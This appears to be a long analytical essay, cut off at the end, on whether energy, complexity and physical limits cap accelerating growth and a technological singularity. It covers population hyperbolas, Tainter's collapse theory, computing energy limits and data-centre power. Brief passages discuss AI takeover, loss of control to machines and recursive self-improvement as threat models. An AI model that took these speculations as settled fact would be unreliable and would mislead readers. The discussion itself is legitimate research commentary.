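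He dates each event to when society began to feel its effects, but people in the 2020s can't use any rule to determine whether AI ranks with the steam engine as a milestone. Historians will find that much easier to judge in a century. This is a serious problem for the method because the forecast depends on the newest milestones, which are the hardest to judge.

### The day the population was due to become infinite

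World population is better evidence than a list of milestones because counting people doesn't require judging which ones are important. Population also followed a hyperbola for a very long time, and its growth has since slowed, which shows that such a trend can end before the date when the curve would reach infinity.

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, published a paper in *Science* with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. According to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), they used 24 estimates of world population covering about 2,000 years, and the best-fitting curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. "Our great-great-grandchildren will not starve," they wrote. "They will be squeezed to death." Some commentators took the paper as a joke about the population panic of the time.

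Korotayev gives a simplified version of their equation, in which the population in millions is 215,000 divided by the number of years left until 2027. The equation matches the historical estimates from the year 1000 to 1970 with an R² of 0.996. For 1850 it gives 1.2 billion people, which is about right, but for 2020 it gives 31 billion, about four times the actual population.

The equation fit the data and also had a plausible mechanism behind it. Von Foerster's team thought the human population could grow faster than exponentially because people communicate and cooperate. Later researchers, including the economist Michael Kremer, made the mechanism more specific. More people means more inventors, and their inventions make it possible to feed more people, including still more inventors.

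The loop broke almost as soon as the paper came out. *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity* puts the departure from the hyperbola in the mid-1960s, Korotayev in the early 1970s, and IBTimes UK around 1993. The dates differ partly because a slowdown in growth takes years to show up clearly in the total population. Although the loop had already broken, von Foerster's equation still forecast the total better than many demographers did during the 1970s and 1980s.

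That force was the tendency of prosperity to produce more people. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026), a Hungarian news article about the prediction, explains that the boom came from better medicine, hygiene and food supplies, which kept more children alive, rather than from parents having more babies. As more children survived, families chose to have fewer, helped by contraception and the move to cities. Modis adds that rising living standards gave people things they would rather do than raise more children. By von Foerster's date, the global birth rate was about half its 1960 level. Origo cites a United Nations projection that the population will peak at 10.3 billion in 2084 and then decline.

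The slowdown in population growth supports the view that growth will level off, but it gives little support to the plateau argument, in which the energy needed to sustain complexity limits growth. Population growth slowed while food supplies were improving, because people wanted smaller families.

### An explosion or an inflection point?

Korotayev thinks von Foerster did discover something real, a turning point at which a very old pattern of acceleration would give way to deceleration. He expects the same of the milestone curves, and his main conclusion is that 2027 and 2029 are signs of an inflection point. In his view the slowdown began decades before those dates, as it did with population. He dates the turn in population to 1973, says that growth in world economic output stopped accelerating at about the same time, and cites researchers who have found slower technological and economic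 progress since then.

He also has a reason to connect the two curves. His colleague Alexey Fomin calculated that the population multiplied by about 2.5 to 2.8 between one of Panov's human milestones and the next, and that the gaps shrank by about the same factor. That would make the number of milestones per year proportional to the number of people. If so, the milestones should have stopped following their hyperbola once population stopped following its own.

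This is a better argument than the curve fits, but it does not quite establish a slowdown. If milestones come in proportion to population, a population that levels off would produce them at a steady rate. The acceleration would end, but change would slow only if the population fell or each new milestone became harder to reach. His evidence for slower progress also dates from 2018 or earlier, before the current AI boom.

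The blogger Scott Alexander suggested in *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019) that AI might restore the feedback loop behind hyperbolic growth. For most of history, he argued, wealth produced more food, which supported more people, who had more new ideas, which created more wealth. The loop broke when richer societies stopped having more children. If AI systems could do research, money would again buy more researchers, because companies could build them, and hyperbolic growth might resume.

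For this to happen, AI systems would have to be good enough to replace human researchers, not just assist them, and ideas would have to keep coming as the number of researchers grew. But the loop would no longer depend on how many children people want. Companies tend to buy more computers as they get richer, though a shortage of chips or electricity could stop them.

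## Does growing complexity end in an energy shortage or a collapse?

A society that adds specialists, institutions and machines has to feed and power them. The plateau argument holds that the resources this takes eventually grow faster than the benefits. If so, the society that builds AI systems might run short of energy before those systems could restart hyperbolic growth.

### Why complex societies become fragile

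The best-known case for this view comes from the American anthropologist Joseph Tainter. Tainter (1988), in *The Collapse of Complex Societies*, looked for one explanation that would cover the western Roman Empire, the Maya cities and the trading society of Chaco Canyon in New Mexico. His explanation has four parts:

1. Societies solve problems, usually by adding something, such as an army, an irrigation system or a tax office.
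2. These additions need energy to keep them going, whether as food, labour or fuel.
3. A more complex society costs more per person.
4. The marginal return, which is the extra benefit from one more unit of investment, often starts to fall at some point.

The fourth part follows because people choose the cheapest and most effective solutions first. American dairy farming is one of Tainter's examples. Between 1850 and 1910, farmers raised the average cow's yield from 2,371 to 3,570 pounds of milk a year through winter milking, better feed and stricter hygiene. But the work per cow rose from 77 to 141 hours a year, so an hour's work produced 17.5% less milk.

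The total benefit can keep rising while the marginal return falls. If three equal investments bring 10, 6 and 3 units of benefit, the total rises from 10 to 16 to 19. The danger is that the society has less and less to spare. When a drought or an invasion comes, it has few reserves, and its taxpayers get so little for their money that many would rather leave or rebel.

Tainter says a society has collapsed only if it maintained its level of complexity for more than one or two generations and then lost much of it within a few decades. He calls a slower or milder loss a decline.

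### How Rome used up its reserves

Rome's conquests paid for themselves at first. Its armies seized treasure that other peoples had built up over generations, and by 167 BC the government could stop taxing Romans at home. But Rome could loot each province only once, and then had to defend and administer it for centuries. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, an essay on Tainter's book, repeats Cicero's complaint of 66 BC that Asia was the only conquest to yield a surplus, which Tainter thought was probably an exaggeration.

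*Resource Transitions and Energy Gain* (Tainter, Allen and colleagues, 2003) describes this as a change in Rome's energy supply. Conquest had given Rome the savings from many past harvests, while taxes gave it only a share of the current one, which was barely enough in normal years. In AD 64, facing a war and the rebuilding of Rome after the Great Fire, Nero cut the silver in the main coin from 98% to 93%. Two centuries later it was down to 1.9%. Between 235 and 284, Rome had 26 legitimate emperors and perhaps 50 usurpers.

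The empire survived that crisis by becoming more complex. Diocletian and Constantine doubled the size of the army, and officials recorded the empire's people and land, down to single households and fields, to work out how much tax was owed. Taxes apparently doubled again between 324 and 364. Farmers who could not pay abandoned their land, and in some provinces a third to a half of the arable land was deserted. In 476, mercenaries whom the government could no longer pay overthrew the last emperor in Italy.

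This history fits the theory well, except that the eastern half of the empire went through the same reforms and lasted almost another thousand years. Falling returns may have made both halves fragile, but they cannot explain why the western half fell so much earlier.

### Falling returns to research

Modern societies, unlike Rome, have research laboratories and might hope to solve their problems through invention, so Tainter's data on invention are probably his most important evidence about the present.

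He found that American patents per scientist and engineer had fallen continuously since 1900. The number of industrial researchers, excluding those on government-funded projects, grew 5.6-fold between 1930 and 1954, while corporate patents rose by only 23% between the late 1930s and the late 1950s. The two periods do not match exactly, but on these figures patents per researcher fell by more than three quarters. A survey of 50 countries found the same trend almost everywhere between the late 1960s and the late 1970s.

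The economist Fritz Machlup, who compiled some of the data, thought most of the decline was due to the growth of military research, which rarely leads to patents. Tainter replied that the decline began long before the Second World War. Patenting also rose and then fell in fields with little or no connection to the military, such as sewing machines and typewriters. This is a good answer to Machlup, but patents are still a crude measure because a trivial patent counts as much as a revolutionary one.

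The spending figures are harder to dismiss. American research spending rose from 0.1% of gross national product in 1920 to 2.6% in 1960. Another 26-fold rise would take it to about 68%. If each discovery keeps getting more expensive, a society cannot maintain the pace of discovery for long by spending a larger share of its income on research. Its income has to grow, or research has to become cheaper. AI might make it cheaper, although AI research may have falling returns of its own.

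### Energy flow from stars to fighter jets

The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson also connects complexity with energy, but over 14 billion years instead of a few thousand. In *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities* (2012), he measures complexity by energy rate density, the energy that flows through a system each second divided by the system's mass. He divides by mass because a star uses vastly more energy than an amoeba without being more complex.

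The table gives some of his values, converted to watts per kilogram.

| System | Energy rate density (W/kg) |
|---|---|
| Milky Way | 0.00001 |
| Sun | 0.0002 |
| Recently evolved plants | 1 |
| Human body | 2 |
| Human brain | 15 |
| Hunter-gatherer society, 300,000 years ago | 3 |
| Early farming society | 10 |
| World society, about 2010 | 50 |
| Society in the most developed countries | 200 |
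| ENIAC, a computer of the 1940s | 6 |
| Cray-1, a supercomputer of the 1970s | 32 |
| Laptop, about 2010 | 28 |
| F-15 fighter jet | 6,100 |

The values are generally higher for systems that appeared later, and the rise has accelerated. Chaisson notes that the growth of a single kind of system often tapers off along an S-curve. He thinks the overall rise is the sum of many such curves.

Chaisson concludes that a technological singularity is real and near, but that it is only one milestone among many in 14 billion years, like the origin of life or the birth of language. This is nearly the last step of the plateau argument, but he reaches it without an energy shortage and expects complexity to keep rising afterwards. Such a milestone could still end the human race. Chaisson thinks it inevitable that something will replace humanity as the most complex system known, and he mentions loss of control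 to machines as one way humanity might become extinct.

In a comment printed with the chapter, Modis called Chaisson's measure the best attempt he had seen to quantify complexity, but objected that nobody would accept its result that a jet engine is a thousand times more complex than a mammal. The values for societies are also debatable, because Chaisson divides all the energy that people use by the mass of their bodies alone, although much of that energy flows through buildings and machines. Including the mass of those buildings and machines would make the values much lower.

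Computers are the worst fit. Chaisson suggests that rising energy rate density may be the underlying reason for Moore's law, which he gives as a doubling of the transistors on a chip about every 18 months. But his values for energy rate density rise only about fourfold in the more than half a century between ENIAC and the laptop, while doubling every 18 months for fifty years would give a factor of about ten billion. The laptop roughly matched early supercomputers using 60 watts, compared with about 22,000 watts for each cabinet of the Cray-1. Engineers had made computers far more capable for the same energy, with little change in energy rate density.

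### Cities that have to keep innovating

The physicists' model of growing cities gives the plateau argument some mathematics. In the model, which Luís Bettencourt, Geoffrey West and colleagues published in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities* (2007), growth leads to a collapse unless innovations keep coming. They compared cities of different sizes and found that wages, patents and similar outputs grow roughly in proportion to population raised to the power 1.15. A city with twice as many people therefore produces about 2.2 times as much, or 11% more per person.

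The model assumes that a city spends its output on keeping its present inhabitants and adding new ones:

d*N*/d*t* = (*Y*₀/*E*)*N*ᵝ − (*R*/*E*)*N*

Here *N* is the population, *Y*₀ sets the level of output, *R* is the resources needed to maintain one person for a year, *E* is the resources needed to add one, and β is the exponent that relates output to population. If β is below 1, upkeep eventually uses up all the output and the population levels off. If β is 1, growth is exponential. If β is above 1 and output exceeds upkeep at the start, the population reaches infinity in a finite time.

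A city doesn't have the resources to reach an infinite population, so it needs an innovation that changes the constants and starts a new cycle. Each cycle is shorter than the last because it begins with more people. When upkeep is small compared with output and β is 1.15, starting with ten times the population shortens the time to reach infinite population by about 30%.

Combined with Tainter's data, this is a serious argument for a plateau. Cities need major innovations at ever shorter intervals, but each innovation takes more researchers than the last, so eventually one will come too late.

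But the model depends on cities turning extra output into extra people. World population grew hyperbolically while something similar was true, and stopped doing so when richer families chose to have fewer children. If a city's people prefer higher incomes to more neighbours, its growth does not head toward infinity, and it has no deadline for its next innovation. The model's value of β also comes mainly from comparing large and small cities, and a single city might not follow the same rule as it grows.

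### What a slowdown might look like

A plateau need not be a disaster. David LePoire's *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity* considers four futures after the acceleration stops: utopia, chaos, a slowdown and a collapse. He gives no probabilities, but he finds examples of systems that reached a limit without falling apart. A young forest that grows back after a fire becomes more complex until a resource such as water runs short, then becomes simpler again and avoids chaos. Programmers sometimes rewrite a tangled program as a simpler one that does more.

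LePoire also imagines two alternative histories. In the first, coal and oil never formed. He thinks progress would probably have slowed before reaching today's technology, because wood would have become scarce in the late nineteenth century with nothing cheap to replace it. In the second, cheap and safe nuclear power spread after the Second World War. Progress might then have kept accelerating, unless the limit was how fast people could adapt to new technology. In that case, more energy would have made the slowdown more comfortable but not prevented it.

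Kent Peacock (2017), in *Energy, Complexity, and the Singularity*, argues that Kurzweil and others greatly underestimate climate change, species loss and how much technology depends on a healthy biosphere. He thinks people should keep developing information technology but should not count on hypothetical advances in AI to rescue them. He would rather rely on human ingenuity, which has a record of getting people through crises.

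This is good advice for anyone tempted to put off dealing with climate change until a superhuman machine can do it. It works as an argument against an intelligence explosion only if environmental damage would disrupt the economy badly enough to stop AI developers before they caused one. Defenders of the singularity would also say that AI might supply more of the ingenuity Peacock relies on.

### Why nobody can date the collapse

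Energy limits have moved before. Tainter himself describes how falling returns on wood in England led to the Industrial Revolution instead of a collapse. As the English cut down their forests, they turned reluctantly to coal, which was dirty and expensive to mine and transport. As miners dug deeper, water flooded the mines, and engineers developed the steam engine to pump it out.

Tainter's theory allows for this. His book includes a curve on which an innovation or an "energy subsidy" makes returns rise again. In *Sustainability of Complex Societies*, Tainter (1995) names developing more energy as part of the solution to modern problems. He is less hopeful about cutting consumption. In *Energy, complexity, and sustainability*, Tainter (2011) argues that societies become complex mostly to solve problems, so they cannot simply decide to consume less. The theory therefore predicts trouble only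 if new energy does not arrive in time, and it provides no way to tell whether that will happen.

New energy sources are also hard to judge in advance. In 2003, Tainter and colleagues classed wind and solar power as "low gain", meaning they yield little more energy than people use to get it. They expected a society based on such sources to spread out across the countryside, probably with a lower standard of living. Solar panels have since become far cheaper. A lower price is not the same as a higher energy gain, but the change shows the risk of treating one decade's technology as a permanent limit.

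The same paper contains a good reason to doubt that poorer energy sources must lead to collapse. Some ants grow fungus on insect droppings, which are rich in energy but scarce, and live in colonies of about a hundred. Leafcutter ants grow theirs on leaves, which are a poorer source but plentiful, and their more complex colonies can contain millions of highly specialised workers. Peasant farming is another low-gain system, and it has lasted for 12,000 years.

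The theory gives no date for collapse, so it is difficult to test on a living society. Patents per scientist had already been falling for most of a century when Tainter published his book, and the United States has not collapsed. Tainter wrote that once returns decline, collapse becomes "a mathematical likelihood" that needs little more than enough time. A society that is still standing cannot prove this wrong, because it may collapse later. Resilience's *The Tainterian dynamic and the advent of the 'Great Simplification'* (2026) applies the theory to the present and suggests that today's many crises are signs of falling returns to complexity. It also reports that Tainter himself has always been reluctant to apply the theory this way, even in an interview this February.

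Historians and archaeologists do not agree on what caused past collapses either. *How Civilizations Fall*, which proposes a rival to Tainter's theory, describes collapse as poorly understood and notes that specialists have explained similar breakdowns in widely different ways. Tainter's theory plausibly explains why some societies became fragile, but it cannot be used to predict whether an energy shortage will come before or after a particular advance in AI.

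### Do machines face the same limits as societies?

In the plateau argument, the complexity of a society and the complexity of its technology are the same kind of burden. The *Your Book Review* essay gives a reason to separate them. Its anonymous reviewer asks why a state cannot stop growing at the best level of complexity, and complains that Tainter's answers are underdeveloped and scattered through the book. One answer is that people get used to public benefits and expect to keep them. Another is that the contest between tax collectors and tax avoiders makes the rules ever more elaborate. By contrast, the reviewer points out, a society can close a laboratory that no longer produces much and keep using its discoveries.

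Machines are more like the laboratory, because engineers can abandon a complicated design and keep the parts that work, as they did when transistors replaced vacuum tubes like ENIAC's. AI specialists also cost less than human ones. Tainter counts long, specialised education among the rising costs of complexity, but developers can copy a trained AI system without training it again.

However, machines depend on the society around them. LePoire points out that fewer and fewer companies could make the most advanced chips as the process became more complex and expensive. When the pandemic disrupted chip production and shipping, car assembly lines had to shut down. A collapse of society would probably stop AI development along with nearly everything else. Falling returns in government or farming could therefore end AI progress even if machines did not face falling returns themselves.

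### Are some problems too hard for any machine?

Computer scientists use "complexity" in another sense. Computational complexity describes how steeply the amount of computing needed rises as a problem gets larger. The standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns home. With 10 cities there are 181,440 possible routes, and with 20 there are about 6 × 10¹⁶.

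If the work doubles with every added city, a computer a million times faster can handle only 20 more cities in the same time. Some critics of the singularity think this limits what AI can do. They argue that most useful tasks are about as hard as the traveling salesman problem, so even a far better machine could solve only slightly larger problems than people can, and would gain only slightly more from solving them. The writer Ramez Naam has made this argument about designing intelligence itself. His examples of hard problems include chemistry and protein folding.

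The blogger Gwern replied in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that nearly every step of this argument is doubtful. The steep rise usually applies to finding a perfect answer in the worst case, and people rarely need one. By 2007, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible one. Chess and Go are also very hard in this technical sense, and computers beat the best humans at both. Protein folding now counts against Naam's argument too, because AlphaFold 2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of many proteins accurately without simulating how they fold.

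Small advantages can also have large effects. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen at his peak with Komodo, a leading chess program of 2016. Based on their ratings, Komodo should win about 94% of games and 99.8% of five-game matches. A shipping company that cut its costs by 1 or 2% could similarly gain a large advantage over rivals whose profits are only a few per cent of revenue.

Naam's calculation about self-improvement has a separate problem. He supposes that the difficulty of designing an intelligence rises with the square of its level, and that a human team has built an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team. He concludes that this AI could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. Gwern objects that the AI could do better just by copying itself. The 70% figure also depends on the team being unable to build anything more intelligent than itself, but in Naam's example the team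 has already done so.

The calculation comes out differently if a team with an ability of 1 can build an AI with an ability of 2, as a chart in Naam's follow-up post assumes. Doubling the ability then multiplies the result by √2, so the next AI has an ability of about 2.8. Later ones reach 3.4 and 3.7, and the series levels off at 4. If the difficulty rises exponentially instead, it levels off at about 3.1. Naam is right that ability reaches a plateau instead of running away, but that plateau is three or four times the ability of the entire human team. The calculation also assumes that every round gets the same amount of time and the same hardware.

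Gwern shows that diminishing returns are compatible with enormous effects. A human has about 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat, but is probably not 113 times as intelligent. Each extra neuron presumably added less than the one before, and humans still ended up in control of the planet. Gwern does not show that an intelligence explosion will happen. Good approximations do not exist for every problem, and one of his answers, that an AI could use more computers, would require more energy.

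## How far can computing grow before energy and physics stop it?

If a machine more intelligent than people needed more power than a country can generate, the runaway argument would fail at its second step, however well societies coped with their own complexity. One set of assumptions puts the power needed at about 2% of the Sun's output, and another puts it at less than a kitchen toaster uses.

### The Erasi equation

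The highest estimate comes from two researchers at the NeuroLinx Research Institute in California. Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, argue that a machine significantly more intelligent than humans is highly unlikely in the foreseeable future because it would use far more energy than people have. They calculate its power with what they call the Erasi equation, short for Energy Requirement for Artificial SuperIntelligence:

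*E*(ASI) = *E*(brain) × *f* × *G* × *s*

- *E*(brain) is the power a human brain uses, 12 watts.
- *f* is how many times more energy a computer needs than a brain for the same computation. They put it at 2.7 × 10¹³, or 27 trillion.
- *G* is the number of people whose combined intelligence the machine has to match, 8 billion.
- *s* is the margin by which it has to beat them. They choose 3 because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's.

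The product is 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts, more than six trillion times the 2022 generating capacity of the United States (1.2 × 10¹² watts). In a more optimistic version, the machine only has to beat one person, so *G* is 1. It then needs 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, about 800 times the American capacity. Stiefel and Coggan conclude that an AI takeover is very unlikely any time soon. They do not think superintelligence is impossible in principle, and suggest that a machine made of organic molecules might be as efficient as a brain.

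The largest term is *f*, and it comes from a single simulation. The Blue Brain Project in Switzerland was building a detailed digital copy of a mouse brain. Simulating 10 million neurons took 270 kilowatts. A human brain has 10,000 times as many neurons, so simulating one would take 2.7 gigawatts (GW). The simulation also needed more than eight hours to compute one second of brain activity. Running the human-scale version in real time, about 30,000 times faster, would take some 81,000 GW.

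That is 6.75 trillion times the brain's 12 watts, not 27 trillion. Stiefel and Coggan seem to have divided incorrectly, because they give the ratio of 2.7 GW to 12 watts as about 900 million when it is 225 million. Correcting the error divides both of their results by four, but both are still far more than people could supply.

### Does a machine have to copy the brain?

The more serious problem is the premise that equal intelligence takes equal computation. Stiefel and Coggan compare mental tasks to pulling a cart, which takes the same energy whether an ox or a car does it, and they rule out "shortcuts" through clever programming. But the weight of the cart and the friction of the road determine how much work it takes to pull, and nobody knows of a similar minimum for mental tasks.

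Simulating a device also tends to take far more computing than doing the device's job. A pocket calculator can multiply two numbers using almost no energy. A program that simulated every transistor in the calculator would give the same answer but use far more energy. Simulating brain cells down to their molecules has the same problem on a larger scale.

By Stiefel and Coggan's figures, a real-time simulation of a human brain would need about 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP/s, over 400 times the 10²¹ FLOP/s that Carlsmith thought would very probably be enough to do the brain's tasks.

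They allow that a machine might imitate the brain without all the biological detail and be 1,000 times more efficient, but say this would reduce the problem without solving it. Yet dividing their result for a single brain by 1,000 gives 9.7 × 10¹¹ watts, less than the generating capacity of the United States. This contradicts their claim that any reasonable assumptions lead to power use orders of magnitude above that of a large industrial nation.

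Replacing the whole population is an even stranger requirement. A machine would have to outthink eight billion people only if it needed to do everything they do, or if all of them spent their time opposing it. Good's intelligence explosion requires a machine that outperforms the people who design machines, who are far fewer. Stiefel and Coggan accept that ten people working together do not produce ten times the output of one, but they still multiply by the entire population. The factor of three matters much less, since raising it to 100 would have little effect compared with the other terms.

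The equation also uses a fixed, low value for computer efficiency. The Blue Brain machine performed about 5 billion operations per joule. Frontier, a supercomputer that Stiefel and Coggan mention in the same paper, performed about 80 billion. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a research note that its publisher calls rough, gives a current figure of about 10 trillion. NVIDIA's Rubin chip comes close to that in 8-bit arithmetic, though a biological simulation would probably need higher precision.

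The table below shows how much the answer depends on these choices. The last two rows use Carlsmith's figures for the brain and Forethought's for chips.

| Assumption | Watts to beat one person threefold | Watts to beat 8 billion people threefold |
|---|---|---|
| Stiefel and Coggan, as published | 9.7 × 10¹⁴ | 7.8 × 10²⁴ |
| With the division corrected | 2.4 × 10¹⁴ | 1.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Corrected, and 1,000 times more efficient | 2.4 × 10¹¹ | 1.9 × 10²¹ |
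| Brain needs 10²¹ FLOP/s | 3 × 10⁸ | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| Brain needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 300 | 2.4 × 10¹² |

For comparison, the world's power stations produce about 3.6 × 10¹² watts on average. The bottom row is optimistic because it assumes that somebody has written the software, and it leaves out cooling and the memory that a brain-sized program would need. The equation can give almost any answer, depending on how much computing the brain's work takes, which neuroscientists do not know. It is good evidence that nobody will soon run a molecular simulation of a human brain in real time, but it is very little evidence about whether a machine could outperform people in some other way.

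### How much power AI uses now

Training Grok 4, a large language model that xAI released in 2025, took about 0.31 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026). Even the one-person version of Stiefel and Coggan's machine would use that much in a little over a second.

The world's AI-focused data centres used 155 TWh in 2025, an average of about 18 GW. Eight billion human brains at 12 watts each use 96 GW, more than five times as much.

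The comparison is closer for single tasks. A typical ChatGPT query uses about 0.3 watt-hours, enough to run a human brain for 90 seconds. A request to an AI agent that reasons through several steps uses around 50 watt-hours, enough for about four hours. The agent therefore uses less energy than a person's brain would if the request completes a day's work, but far more if it completes ten minutes' work.

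Stiefel and Coggan would not accept this as evidence against their argument, because they say human-level intelligence requires agency and the ability to adapt, not just success in limited domains such as writing text. No existing system shows how much energy a superintelligence would use. But AI agents now write software using tens of watt-hours, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a machine must perform all of the brain's computation to do the brain's work.

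### The least energy a computation can use

Physics does set a minimum for one basic operation, erasing a bit. A bit is either 0 or 1, and erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it was before. Two possible states become one, so the bit becomes more orderly. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total disorder to fall, so the surroundings have to become more disordered, which happens when the computer gives off heat. The least heat it can give off is the Landauer limit:

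*E* = *kT* ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), *T* is the temperature in kelvins and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature the limit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can erase at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bits.

Forethought uses this limit to estimate how much more efficient chips could become:

1. An operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and returns 8, so it erases at least 8. Allowing for intermediate steps, Forethought rounds this up to 10.
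2. At 10 erasures per operation, a joule could pay for at most 3 × 10¹⁹ operations.
3. Current chips manage about 10¹³, so they could improve about three million-fold.

Only a small part of this looks reachable with today's kind of chip. Forethought cites an Epoch AI estimate that current technology has room for about a 200-fold improvement. The remaining 15,000-fold would require a different technology. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the energy efficiency of AI hardware has been improving by about 40% a year. At that rate, hardware would reach the limit of current technology in about 16 years and the Landauer limit in about 44.

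A computer that never erased anything could go beyond the limit. In reversible computing, each step keeps enough information to run backwards, so no bits are lost. Forethought thinks such machines might let computing grow further. Stiefel and Coggan accept that they work in principle but doubt they could run fast enough to be useful.

Manufacturers could also make more chips. Forethought wrote in its note that AI then used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity, and that this share could perhaps rise a hundredfold. It also wrote that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy uses now. Together these allow a 300,000-fold increase, and collecting all of the Sun's output in space would allow a billion times more.

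These are physical limits, and Forethought deliberately leaves out human constraints. Supplying 3,000 times today's energy would take about a third of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, leaving little room for farms or forests. The first step is also smaller now, because AI's share of electricity had reached 0.5% by 2025.

A more cautious calculation still leaves room for a lot of growth. If AI's share rises from 0.5% to 10% of today's electricity, a 20-fold increase, and chip efficiency improves 200-fold and then stops improving, the world would have 4,000 times as much AI computing as it has now. Starting from roughly 7 × 10²² operations per second, the total would reach nearly 3 × 10²⁶, which is above Kurzweil's figure for all living human brains combined. But if computing capacity kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would reach that limit in about nine years.

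### What holds data centres back today

The world currently has enough electricity for AI, but developers have trouble getting it to the places where they want to build.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, about 1.5% of the world's electricity. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that this was 17% more than the year before, while total electricity demand grew by 3%. Consumption by AI-focused data centres rose by 50%, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. It rose even though the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, because more people use AI, and video generation or agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

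The newest forecast is in the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* reports that the IEA expects data centres to use 1,000 TWh by 2030 and AI to account for about three quarters of the increase. AI would then use roughly 540 TWh.

Other forecasters expect more. In Epoch AI's guide *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) calculates that AI data centres in the United States alone could need 100 GW by 2030 if the current trend continues. Epoch AI notes that data centres typically draw 60–80% of their capacity, so these would use between 530 and 700 TWh a year. That is at least about as much as the IEA expects for the whole world. The IEA says it lowered its forecast because of shortages of power equipment, memory chips and advanced chip packaging.

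The electricity grid is one of the slowest parts of the infrastructure behind computing to expand. Panorama's *I data center per l'IA sono pronti ma restano al buio*, an Italian article about the IEA's findings, says that a data centre takes two or three years to build, while a high-voltage line or substation takes about twice as long. Transformer deliveries that used to take 6 to 12 months now take 24 to 48. In Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland, planned data centres would need far more power than the grid can currently deliver at its peak, and the IEA says that "not all this prospective capacity will be built".

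Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) forecasts that developers will build half of the proposed data centres larger than 100 megawatts (MW), and that half of those built will reach their planned power. Only a quarter of the planned power would then be in use.

Some developers avoid the wait by installing gas turbines on site. Ostrovsky mentions that xAI got a 140 MW data centre running in 122 days this way. But an AI data centre's demand can swing by more than half its capacity within a second, and the IEA finds that a reliable on-site gas plant needs 30–70% more generating equipment than the demand alone would require. Turbines are also scarce, with orders up 70% in 2025.

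Ostrovsky nevertheless thinks the United States will probably find enough power. Electricity is cheap compared with AI chips, so a company that can afford the chips can usually afford to pay extra for power. Data centres could also partially shut down when demand peaks. If this cut their annual consumption by 0.25%, the existing grid would have room for another 76 GW. Ostrovsky admits this must be difficult, or data centres would already be doing it.

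These delays could easily slow AI development by several years, but they are weak evidence for a permanent plateau because companies can build more transformers and power lines. Despite the shortages, the 93 AI sites that the IEA tracks by satellite grew from under 2 GW to 17 GW in two years, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*.

### When would one site need all the world's electricity?

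Epoch AI found that the record power capacity for a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Growth this fast cannot last. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest, Amazon's New Carlisle site, has about 1,037 MW for its computing hardware in November 2026. The whole city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average.

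If that continued, the largest site would pass the following levels:

| Level | Power | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Largest power plant in the United States | 7 GW | early 2029 |
| All AI-focused data centres in 2025 | 18 GW | spring 2030 |
| All of American industry in 2025 | 120 GW | summer 2032 |
| All the world's electricity in 2025 | 3,630 GW | late summer 2036 |

The last level is the world's average electricity generation in 2025, about 3.6 TW (31,800 TWh divided by the 8,760 hours in a year). New Carlisle's capacity would have to double 11.8 times to reach it, which would take 9.8 years. If the world's electricity supply grew by 3% a year, catching up would take only about four months longer.

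Growth must therefore slow before 2036, and probably well before, since nobody will give one data centre all the electricity that American industry uses. It may be slowing already. The largest site on Epoch AI's list of current projects, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028, when the trend would require about 3,600 MW. But Epoch AI lists only sites where construction has started, so a larger one could still appear in time.

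A slowdown at the largest site would not necessarily slow AI as a whole. Ostrovsky expects companies to connect several data centres with fibre-optic cable and train one model across all of them, since training could need 10 GW by the end of the decade, more than any American power plant produces.

Computing capacity would also keep growing for a while after the power supply stopped growing. The record site's computing capacity has grown faster than its power because each new generation of chips does more with the same electricity. If New Carlisle's power supply stayed fixed but Amazon kept replacing its chips, a 40% annual gain in efficiency would give the site about 29 times as much computing capacity after ten years.

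We can't tell from these dates how capable AI will be when growth in computing slows. On Stiefel and Coggan's assumptions, Colossus 2 has less than 1% of the speed needed to simulate one human brain in real time, and a plateau in the next few years would leave AI far short of superintelligence. If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough for one brain, Colossus 2 already has the speed of nearly three million brains, though not the memory. Energy would then not prevent human-level machines, but it would limit how many could run. Developers can also make their programs more efficient without using more power.

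## What can an S-curve forecast, and how have such forecasts done?

Forecasters can estimate where a growth trend will end by fitting an S-curve to the growth so far and reading the ceiling off the curve. They don't need to know whether energy, chips or something else will stop the growth. Theodore Modis, who compiled the list of 28 milestones, has done this more than almost anybody. He put his total at between 15,000 and 20,000 fits in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007). In his 2012 chapter, he argued that no exponential trend has much more than a tenfold rise left. If he is right, we can rule out the singularity without a theory of energy or social complexity.

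### Where the tenfold limit comes from

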